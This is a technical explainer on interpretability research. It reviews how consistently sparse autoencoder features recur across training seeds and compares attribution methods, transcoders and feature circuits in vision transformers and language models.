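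However, neither of those studies used a partly frozen SAE, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from learning the directions. The ReLU SAEs of Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that this omission may matter for images. In their dictionaries for the standard vision transformer and SigLIP, the largest overlap between two atoms was 0.2111 on all three datasets, compared with about 0.75 or more in all the TopK and matching-pursuit dictionaries. The largest overlap among 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions would be about 0.21, so the ReLU atoms had probably barely moved from the same random start. The ReLU SAEs nevertheless explained at least 93% of the variance in every configuration, and descriptions of their features predicted activity better than descriptions of the TopK features did.

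## Whether a second training run finds the same features

Training an SAE starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. Repeating the training with another seed can produce a different dictionary, even on the same activations and with the same settings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on part of the language model Llama 3 8B. SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. The problem also appeared in two other language models and with several types of SAE. A feature that appears in only one run may therefore depend more on that run than on the model.

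Runs can disagree because many dictionaries may achieve almost the same loss, and the atoms' random starting directions can affect which one training reaches. The encoder may add to the problem. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations with known features, then kept the dictionary fixed and optimised the feature strengths separately for each activation. For a ReLU SAE with 3,072 features, this raised the correlation with the true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. The encoder's strengths were therefore inaccurate, and Choi and colleagues suspect that adjusting the atoms to fit inaccurate strengths makes runs learn different dictionaries.

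### How to measure agreement

Two dictionaries can contain the same features in a different order, so a comparison has to work out which feature corresponds to which. The usual method has three steps:

1. Compute the cosine between every atom in one dictionary and every atom in the other. This decoder cosine is 1 for atoms that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.
2. Pair the atoms one to one so that the sum of the cosines is as large as possible. A standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, finds this pairing.
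3. Report the average cosine of the pairs, or the share of pairs above a threshold such as 0.7.

A cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.14. The average cosine is harder to interpret, since 0.5 could mean that half the features have an exact partner and the rest have none, or that every feature has a partner 60 degrees away.

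### Features, subspaces and effects

Suppose one run learns two perpendicular features, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), and another run learns the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, b₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and b₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). The best match for each feature has a cosine of 0.71, which passes a threshold of 0.7 but fails one of 0.75, even though the two pairs span the same plane. With four perpendicular features, a suitable rotation leaves every best match at 0.5, so the runs would appear to have nothing in common at a threshold of 0.7.

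Even when two runs find features that span the same subspace and partly match, removing a feature can have very different effects in each run. In the first run, the activation (1, 3) is 1 × a₁ + 3 × a₂, and in the second it is 2.83 × b₁ + 1.41 × b₂. Both reconstructions are exact, but removing a₁ subtracts (1, 0) from the activation, while removing its match b₁ subtracts (2, 2).

Whether training would settle on a rotated pair depends on the data. If a₁ and a₂ were separate concepts that rarely occurred together, the unrotated pair would be better, because it describes (1, 0) with one feature. The rotated pair can't describe (1, 0) exactly, since feature strengths can't be negative. By contrast, the four atoms that reconstruct the circle of hues work just as well when rotated by 45 degrees. If all hues are equally common, the loss doesn't favor one set over another, so the seed determines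 which one training finds.

### Stable and unstable features in language models

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied what distinguishes features that recur across training runs from those that don't. They tested only language models (GPT-2, Gemma-2 and Pythia). In the main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and about 10% were unstable.

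To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, the researchers set features from each group to zero and measured the damage. They removed four times as many unstable features because these are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the unstable features still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less, so stable features carry most of the useful signal in this model. Unstable features often responded to superficial properties of the text. Automatic explanations mentioned a "substring" for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of stable features.

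The unstable features from one run, however, lay largely in the same subspace as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but individual features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many unstable features may therefore be different choices of direction within a subspace that every run finds, as in the rotation example.

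The shared region in GPT-2 is low-dimensional only compared with the space the stable features occupy. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features occupy roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and the stable ones about 620. Subspaces this large overlap a good deal by chance. A random subspace of 475 dimensions would capture about 62% of the squared length of an average direction. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

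With longer training, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a larger difference. At nearly the same sparsity, 0.3% of a ReLU SAE's features were unstable, compared with 9.8% for a TopK SAE, but the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83% versus 89%). Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs.

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predicted them from a single run, again only in language models. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature was to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary.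 Features in crowded regions recurred more often, which surprised Lim and colleagues because a crowded region should leave more freedom for different runs to learn different directions.

They also checked two ways high cosines might be misleading. When they randomly rotated one of the dictionaries, which preserves its internal geometry, no pair reached a cosine of 0.7. Matched stable features were usually active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. For these features, similar directions do seem to indicate that the features respond to similar things.

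### Removing matched features from DINOv2

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) directly tested whether SAEs from different training runs agree on the effects of features in image encoders. In each setting, Li trained five SAEs on one layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and matched every sampled feature to one in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs.

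For each pair, Li subtracts one feature's contribution from every token, runs the remaining layers and records the change δ in all of the encoder's output tokens. Removing the matched feature in the same way gives a change δ′. The output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over 500 test images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. If δ′ had the same direction as δ but half its size, ε would be exactly 0.25. If removing the matched feature did nothing, ε would be 1. The same formula gives 5 for the rotated features above, if one applies it to what they subtract from the activation (1, 3).

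| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 | 11.9% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,301 | 1,038 | 40.5% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41.3% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 | 69.9% |

One cosine compares the features' decoder directions, and the other compares their encoder weights. Chance can't explain the passes. When Li matched features to SAEs with random, frozen decoder directions, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. Li also assigned features the wrong partners from the trained SAEs, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed.

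In SAEs of equal size, the share of feature pairs that pass rises from 11.9% at layer 6 of DINOv2 to 40.5% at layer 11. The layer 11 figure is weaker evidence than the others because Li used that setting to design the test. The features already differed at layer 6 itself, and comparing only what the two features contribute there predicted the result for all but 34 of the 2,560 pairs. The low share at layer 6 is therefore probably not mainly due to edits there passing through more of the network, which gives small differences more opportunity to grow. With only two layers, it is unclear whether agreement rises steadily through the network.

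Similar directions are not enough for a pass. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 fail. The error in the features' contributions at the edited layer is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures how similarly the two features' strengths vary across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 0.29, so even this pair would miss the limit of 0.25. But a strict limit doesn't explain the low share at layer 6, which rises only to 16.3% when the limit is doubled to 0.5.

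Feature splitting doesn't explain it either. When Li replaced the matched feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE, the number of passes at layer 6 rose only from 304 to 345. This result doesn't rule out a subspace shared by the two runs, because the weighted sum gives each feature one fixed weight, but in the rotation example, rebuilding a₁'s contribution from those of b₁ and b₂ takes different weights for different activations.

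Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, while Stevens and colleagues used 1.2 million, so the exact shares may not apply to larger SAEs. Li's results still show that an engineer can't assume a well-matched feature from another run will have the same effect.

### Archetypal SAEs

Archetypal SAEs, the type behind the 32,000 DINOv2 features in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, are meant to make runs agree by tying the atoms to the data. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, group an encoder's activations into 32,000 clusters and take the centre of each. The dictionary is then

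D = WC + Λ

The rows of C are the fixed cluster centres. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so WC makes every atom a weighted average of centres. This prevents atoms from pointing in directions unrelated to the data. Λ is a small, bounded correction that lets atoms move slightly outside the region the centres enclose.

Over four training runs on DINOv2, matched atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the archetypal SAE, compared with 0.54 for TopK and 0.71 for ReLU. It explained 89.3% of the variance, almost as much as TopK's 89.5%. Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects and tested whether a single feature could detect each kind of object. For DINOv2, the average accuracy was 94% with the archetypal SAE and 81% with TopK.

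Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that runs agree because they start from the same point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so each atom begins exactly at a cluster centre. Since every run uses the same centres, all runs begin with the same dictionary. Their agreement after training may only mean that the atoms haven't moved far. Runs that started with different dictionaries and converged on the same one would be better evidence.

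To test this, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting atoms. The distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between matched atoms, so lower values mean better agreement.

| SAE on DINOv2 | Starting atoms | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| TopK | Cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 |

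Brzozowski and Chung also started archetypal SAEs from random dictionaries, though only on the language model Pythia-160m. The average distance from an atom to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training. For ordinary TopK SAEs with the same start, it ended at 0.17, so the archetypal constraint made agreement worse in this experiment.

Their other objection is that if activations have a large mean, the cluster centres all lie in roughly the same direction from the origin and have a high cosine similarity even when they represent different things. The average cosine between DINOv2 centres was 0.30, and it fell to about zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would solve the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

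The objection about the starting point is convincing, since agreement between runs that begin with identical atoms is weak evidence of convergence. It is less clear how much of the 0.93 the shared starting point explains. The DINOv2 experiment used only images of rabbits, from Fel and colleagues' public example, and Brzozowski and Chung didn't vary the settings. They also didn't repeat the collage test, so that result still stands. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

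A fixed starting point can still be useful because it lets another laboratory obtain nearly the same dictionary. But agreement between the two dictionaries no longer suggests that the encoder itself determines the features.

### Other ways to make runs agree

A simpler remedy is to penalise large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²) to the loss. The decoder vectors in its main experiments have a fixed length, so the penalty affects only the encoder. The paper counts a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both match those of a single feature in another run, with cosine similarities above 0.7. In TopK SAEs for the language model Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the shared fraction of live features from under 2% to about 35%.

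The penalty also left about 90% of the features dead. In one configuration, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, and 35% of those, or about 600, were shared, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an SAE of that size without the penalty. Li's results for DINOv2 are consistent with this, since halving the dictionary at layer 11 raised the share of passing pairs from 40.5% to 69.9%.

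The penalty also seemed to double the success rate of steering, from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, the 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE because they had no valid explanation. Counting these as failures lowers the rate to 8.0%. The only test on images used the raw pixels of handwritten digits, so it provides little evidence about image encoders.

Choi and colleagues remove the encoder. Their method alternates between optimising the strengths for each activation and updating the dictionary, and it penalises similar atoms that are active together. On two vision and two language models, it improved agreement between training runs by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for strengths, relative to the average of six types of SAE. The improvement over the best of the six would be smaller. Optimising every activation separately also takes more computation than using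 an encoder.

In their synthetic experiments, methods whose runs agreed more closely also tended to recover more of the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90. This gives some reason to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, but the synthetic data has one correct dictionary by design, which may not be true of real activations.

Another option is to train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues did this for GPT-2. After brief further training, the combined dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

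### What a single dictionary can support

Because features vary between training runs, a dictionary can't be treated as the model's unique list of parts. Paulo and Belrose suggest viewing it as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". If a dictionary lacks a feature for a concept, that is weak evidence that the encoder doesn't represent the concept, because another seed might produce the feature. Stevens and colleagues used one dictionary per encoder, so the seed could also explain why they found a Brazil feature only in CLIP. Training several SAEs per encoder would let them check whether dictionaries differ more between encoders than between seeds.

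Edits remain informative even when a feature doesn't recur. Suppressing the "blue feathers" feature, for example, shows something about CLIP whether or not another SAE learns the same direction. Features can also help engineers find or correct a particular fault, provided they test the edits on the model. A new SAE requires new tests, because a feature with the same label may have a different effect.

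Recurrence doesn't prove that a feature matches a human concept either. For example, every run may learn the same merged feature for ducks and water. Li tried to check whether features that pass the ablation test keep their meaning in another run, by naming features after COCO's labelled objects. Over 90% of the sampled features matched no object well enough to be named, so the question remains open for image encoders.

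## Attribution in image models: which patches and features produced an output

A dictionary shows what an image encoder can represent, but not what led to the answer for one photograph. Attribution methods assign each pixel or patch xᵢ a number for its contribution to an output F(x), usually the score a classifier gives one class. Laid over the photograph, these numbers form a heatmap called a saliency map.

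Three formulas underlie many of the methods:

- **Gradient times input:** xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ
- **Integrated gradients:** (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα
- **Ablation:** F(x) − F(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ measures how fast the score F changes when xᵢ changes slightly. Multiplying it by xᵢ estimates how much the score would change if xᵢ were set to zero, assuming that rate stays constant. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from a baseline x′ to the photograph x. The baseline represents the absence of the input and is often a black image. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). Averaging helps when the score has levelled off. If more blue no longer raises the "waterbird" score, the gradient for blue is zero, even though the score would be much lower without any blue. Ablation uses no gradients, but it requires running the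 model again for each part removed.

If the model is linear and the baseline is zero, all three formulas give each input an attribution equal to its weight times its value. The formulas can disagree on real networks because those networks aren't linear.

### Two causes that can replace each other

Suppose the "waterbird" score is simply the stronger of two signals, y = max(f₁, f₂), with f₁ = 2 for the water and f₂ = 1.9 for the bill. With a baseline of zero, the methods give these attributions:

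| Method | Water (f₁) | Bill (f₂) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ablation, one signal at a time | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley values | 1.05 | 0.95 | 2 |

A small change in f₁, the water, changes y by the same amount, while a small change in f₂, the bill, has no effect, so gradient times input attributes all of y to the water. Integrated gradients gives the same result because f₁ stays larger than f₂ at every step of the fade-in. However, removing the water lowers y only to 1.9, because the bill then determines y.

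Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. A signal's Shapley value is the average of what it contributes when added, taken over every possible order of adding the signals. If the water is added first, it contributes 2 and the bill contributes 0. If the bill is added first, it contributes 1.9 and the water contributes 0.1. The Shapley values are therefore (2 + 0.1)/2 = 1.05 for the water and (0 + 1.9)/2 = 0.95 for the bill.

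All four rows are correct, but they measure different things. Gradient times input identifies the signal that the score currently follows, ablation shows whether deleting the water would change the label, and Shapley values divide the credit between causes that could replace each other. Gradient times input is also sensitive to small changes in the signals. If the water signal fell to 1.8, gradient times input would give the water 0 and the bill 1.9, while the Shapley values would move only to 0.9 and 1.0. But 196 image patches have about 10⁵⁹ possible subsets, too many to compute exact Shapley values, so practical methods estimate them from samples.

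### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM uses gradients at the network's last grid of activations instead of tracing them back to the pixels. For each channel k, it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions to get a weight αₖ. The heatmap is ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ), where Aₖ is the channel's activation at each position and the ReLU zeroes positions that would lower the class score. The heatmap is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for ViT-B/16, and is enlarged to the size of the image. Grad-CAM suits convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image and usually average the final grid to classify it. In a plain vision transformer, the classifier often reads only the CLS token, so the final patch tokens have zero gradient. The usual fix is to use the patch tokens at the input to the last layer.

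Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the model to the pixels. In the simplest rule, if a unit computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the first input receives the fraction w₁x₁/y of the unit's relevance. The total stays the same at every layer, which is called conservation. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, adds rules for attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the image. It gives each factor half of the relevance. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, argue that conservation makes a map a true decomposition of the prediction, whereas other methods merely rank pixels. But conservation isn't enough to make a map right, because a rule that gave the whole score to the top-left pixel would also conserve it.

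### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching applies the idea of ablation inside the network. Suppose a researcher has a photograph of a duck on a pond and a copy with the pond replaced by grass. She runs the model on both, then reruns it on the pond image with one activation replaced by its value from the grass run. The drop in the "waterbird" score is the causal effect of that replacement. This edit is less artificial than setting the activation to zero because the model produced the copied value itself, although the combination with the other activations may still be unusual.

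Each activation needs its own run, which becomes slow with thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass. If u is the original activation, u′ the replacement and m the output of interest, the estimated drop is

(∂m/∂u) · (u − u′)

With u′ = 0, this estimate is gradient times input and has the same weakness. For the water signal in the earlier example, it predicts a drop of 2 when the real drop is 0.1. The estimate is more reliable when the replacement is close to the original or the later layers behave almost linearly.

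### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a convincing saliency map, such as one that highlights the bird in an image, is weak evidence of how the classifier works. An edge detector with no access to the classifier produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. The paper proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

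The first test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, until no trained weights remained. The second test trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about what makes a picture a "0" or a "7", so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The first test used InceptionV3 on ImageNet, and both tests used smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

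The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because it produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its combination with Grad-CAM also failed.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers. The outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks had become random, because both methods multiply by the pixel values, which leaves the image visible. The maps still resembled the original maps when the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions, but when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

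A method that fails these tests is a poor guide to what a network has learned, but passing them doesn't show that a method is a good guide. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. Binder et al. (2022) found that maps made of random noise easily score well when the top layers are randomised, so ranking methods by this test favours noisy maps. They also note that LRP and Guided Backpropagation do poorly on it, yet beat several gradient methods in tests that work by hiding parts of the image.

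The problem persists in newer methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from a new variant called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of VGG16, a convolutional network, were randomised. Such a map may show which parts of the image earlier layers respond to, but it can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another, because that choice depends on the randomised layers.

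### Recent evaluations on vision transformers

Rankings of attribution methods from convolutional networks carry over poorly to transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven vision transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with known object outlines. The methods' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.35 between pairs of networks.

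The table shows two of their measures for ViT-B/16, which has the same basic design as CLIP's encoder, and for EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute. "Peak" is the fraction of images in which the map's highest point lies within a box around the object. "Share" is the fraction of the map that lies on the object itself. A dash means the paper gives no value.

| Method | ViT-B/16, peak | ViT-B/16, share | EfficientViT-B2, peak | EfficientViT-B2, share |
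|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Gradient times input | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | – | 0.90 | – |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | – | – |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. By the peak measure, Grad-CAM is the best method on one transformer and worse than a random point on the other. The peak measure is also easy to score well on, because objects in ImageNet tend to be large and central. *HiLRP* reports that a fixed central blob, independent of the image, can nearly reach the maximum score. The stricter measure is the share of the map that falls on the object, and no method Nishankar and colleagues tested exceeded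 60% for any network.

They also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it. This counts evidence against a class as evidence for it. It also discards the signs, which were the part of gradient times input and integrated gradients that changed when weights were randomised in the 2018 tests. The low scores of these two methods may therefore be partly due to taking absolute values.

A larger problem with localisation scores is that a model doesn't have to use the object. If CLIP labels a bird by the water behind it, an accurate map would highlight the water and score badly. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 models on pet photographs and chest X-rays and found that some predicted well even though almost none of the attribution fell on the marked region. Either the maps were wrong or the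 models relied on something else, and a localisation score can't distinguish the two. In most comparisons, larger models did not score better.

Tests of faithfulness avoid this problem by changing the image and checking whether the output responds as the map predicts. Nishankar and colleagues used a common version that alters random sets of pixels, and found no significant difference between the 11 methods they compared (p = 0.57). The test's settings probably explain much of this, because each set contained 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.4%, and so small a change may barely affect a classifier. The researchers acknowledge that the result is specific to these settings.

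Removing whole patches shows clearer differences between attribution methods. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) blacks out all 196 patches one at a time, first from least to most important and then in the opposite order. The faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two curves. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34, a Grad-CAM variant called AGCAM 0.37, and the paper's own BiCAM 0.38. The gap between rollout and LRP is more persuasive than BiCAM's small lead. Heavily blacked-out images are unlike ordinary training data, so part of each drop in the curves may come from the damage to the image rather than the missing evidence.

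*HiLRP* extends relevance propagation to newer transformers. In five of them, existing rules let the total relevance shrink to zero or grow several times over, yet the maps still did well on localisation tests. The new rules prevent these changes in the total, and the paper reports a peak score of 0.97 on EfficientViT against 0.55 for Grad-CAM. That comparison makes the method look better than it should, because SmoothGrad reached 0.92 on the same network in the benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?*, which has the same lead author. The two papers also give different explanations for Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT. *HiLRP* attributes it to a missing final grid of activations. The benchmark's explanation is more credible because it rests on a measurement, which found a 7 × 7 grid with unusually even activations.

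None of these evaluations identifies a method that works on every vision transformer. On a plain vision transformer, Grad-CAM and AttnLRP find the object clearly more often than chance, while attention rollout does so barely more often than chance. The most direct way to check the attribution for a single important prediction is still to remove the highlighted patches, preferably in more than one way, and run the model again.

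### From patches to features

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the output, but not which features the model used there. If the highlighted patch contains a bird's bill in front of blue water, the model may have used the shape of the bill, the colour of the water or both. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats finding concepts as dictionary learning and measuring their importance as attribution, so the attribution formulas used for pixels can also be applied to features.

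For an SAE feature with strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, gradient times input becomes fᵢ(dᵢ · g), where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. If a "water" feature has strength 4 and dᵢ · g = 0.3, its attribution is 1.2. If only a linear classifier follows, removing the feature would lower the output by exactly this amount. With more layers in between, the attribution is an estimate and can be wrong, as in the water and bill example.

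One can also apply attribution in the other direction and ask which patches produced a feature. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, did this for CLIP ViT-L/14, using Matryoshka SAEs trained on 500 million patches per layer. Their method, CaFE, has three steps:

1. Find the token on which a feature is strongest.
2. Treat the feature's strength on that token as the output, and pass relevance back through the SAE's encoder and the earlier layers with AttnLRP.
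3. Map the relevance onto the image patches. Han and colleagues call the result the feature's effective receptive field.

In one study, a feature labelled "despair" was strongest on a patch of bare floor in a photograph, while the map of its causes pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The study reports that the feature is active only when the pills appear together with a frowning face. A "roaring face" feature similarly depended on the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth. Someone who labelled these features from the active patches alone would see only the floor and the mouth, and miss the other parts of the image that the features depend on.

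The maps were tested by inserting patches from the original image into a blank one, highest-ranked first, and measuring how quickly the feature recovered. Across the layers tested, patches chosen by attribution restored the feature much faster than the patches where it was most active. AttnLRP did better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and an estimate of Shapley values. The faster recovery with attribution is good evidence that where a feature is active is a poor guide to what caused it, although a few patches on a blank image are an unusual input.

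It is less certain how often the two locations differ. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Before layer 9, mismatches were rare and involved only features active on the CLS token. They peaked at about 14% at layer 22, but with 100 features, sampling error alone gives that figure a range of roughly 9% to 22%. The inspection was also subjective and relied on AttnLRP being right. Ro and colleagues' crop test classed more features as global (29% in a smaller CLIP model), but it doesn't trace causes.

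Features that need a combination of things are hard to attribute. Suppose a "despair" feature's activation were min(f₁, f₂), where f₁ = 2 is the signal from the pills and f₂ = 1.9 is the signal from the face. Removing either signal would reduce the feature to zero, so ablation would attribute the full 1.9 to each. Gradient times input would attribute 1.9 to the face and nothing to the pills. A single heatmap can't show that both are necessary. Showing that requires removing each one separately.

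### Transcoders and the path through the layers

An SAE describes the activations at one layer but does not show how the features there produce features in later layers. A transcoder is meant to show part of this by approximating an MLP, the small network that processes each token separately. It converts the MLP's input vector into a few active features and uses them to predict the output vector. Each feature's contribution to the residual stream is then known and can be traced into later layers.

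In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer j is

ŷⱼ = Σ zᵢWᵢⱼ, summed over all layers i ≤ j

where zᵢ contains the feature strengths at layer i and Wᵢⱼ is a learned matrix. Because the prediction is a sum, each layer's contribution to it can be read off directly.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on two versions of CLIP and replaced the real MLP outputs with the transcoders' predictions, so errors in early layers could build up in later ones. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent for the transcoders with 128 active features per token.

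| Encoder and dataset | Original | CLS token only, all layers | All tokens, last five layers | All tokens, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32, CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 62.08 | 51.12 |
| B/32, COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 39.12 |
| B/32, ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.44 | 68.90 |
| B/16, CIFAR-100 | 65.97 | 65.92 | 65.56 | 58.82 |
| B/16, COCO | 43.56 | 43.62 | 43.58 | 42.08 |
| B/16, ImageNet-100 | 84.34 | 84.02 | 84.32 | 80.94 |

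Replacing every MLP with transcoders for every token preserved between 83% and 97% of the original accuracy. Replacing them only for the CLS token gave nearly perfect results, but this is weaker evidence for the transcoders because the patch tokens keep their real MLPs and the CLS token can still collect information from them through attention. A useful baseline would be the accuracy that remains after deleting the CLS token's MLP outputs. The attention layers were never replaced, so the transcoders explain only part of the computation.

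Ordinary transcoders, which work on one layer at a time, did about as well as the cross-layer version. With everything replaced in B/32, they scored 70.10% on ImageNet-100, compared with 68.90% for the cross-layer version. The reason to use the cross-layer version is therefore its attribution between layers, which Chatzoudis and colleagues measure by how far each layer's contribution extends in the direction of the total. If two layers contribute (1, 0) and (1, 1), the total is (2, 1) and their shares are 2/5 and 3/5. Most of the credit went to the layer's own features for patch tokens, but it was spread over many layers for the CLS token.

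To check these shares, they removed the highest-ranked layer's contribution to the last MLP output in B/32, and separately kept only the top four of the 12 contributions. On ImageNet-100, the first edit lowered accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94% and the second left it at 80.56%, as expected if the ranking is right. On CIFAR-100, both edits lowered accuracy by similar amounts, from 61.31% to 59.68% and 59.96% respectively. On COCO, neither made much difference. The ranking has clear support on one of the three datasets, and even that result would be easier to judge with a comparison to randomly chosen layers.

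The shares may also reflect the transcoder more than CLIP. Information that enters the residual stream at layer 3 can remain there at layer 11, so features at either layer could supply it. The training loss rewards an accurate total but doesn't determine which layer gets the credit.

### Circuits of features

A circuit is a small set of features and the links between them that accounts for an output. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, build circuits from SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders. They trained TopK SAEs at every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images, and used attribution patching to estimate the links. The importance of the link from feature u to a feature d in the next layer is

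I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the score of the class and u′ is the feature's median strength. Suppose a "green" feature is 3 above its median, each unit of it raises a "Granny Smith" feature by 0.2, and each unit of that raises the class score by 0.5. The link's importance is then 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. The method picks the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before with the strongest links to those, and so on back to the start.

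For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit began with features for green in layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appeared at layer 6, features for round fruit at layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths at layer 9.

To measure faithfulness, Kim and colleagues set every feature outside the circuit to its median and computed how much of the class score remained. A 0% result is the score with all features at their medians, and 100% is the full model's score. They averaged the result over circuits of different sizes, using 1,500 ImageNet images.

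| Circuit | Labelled-image ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| SAE features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
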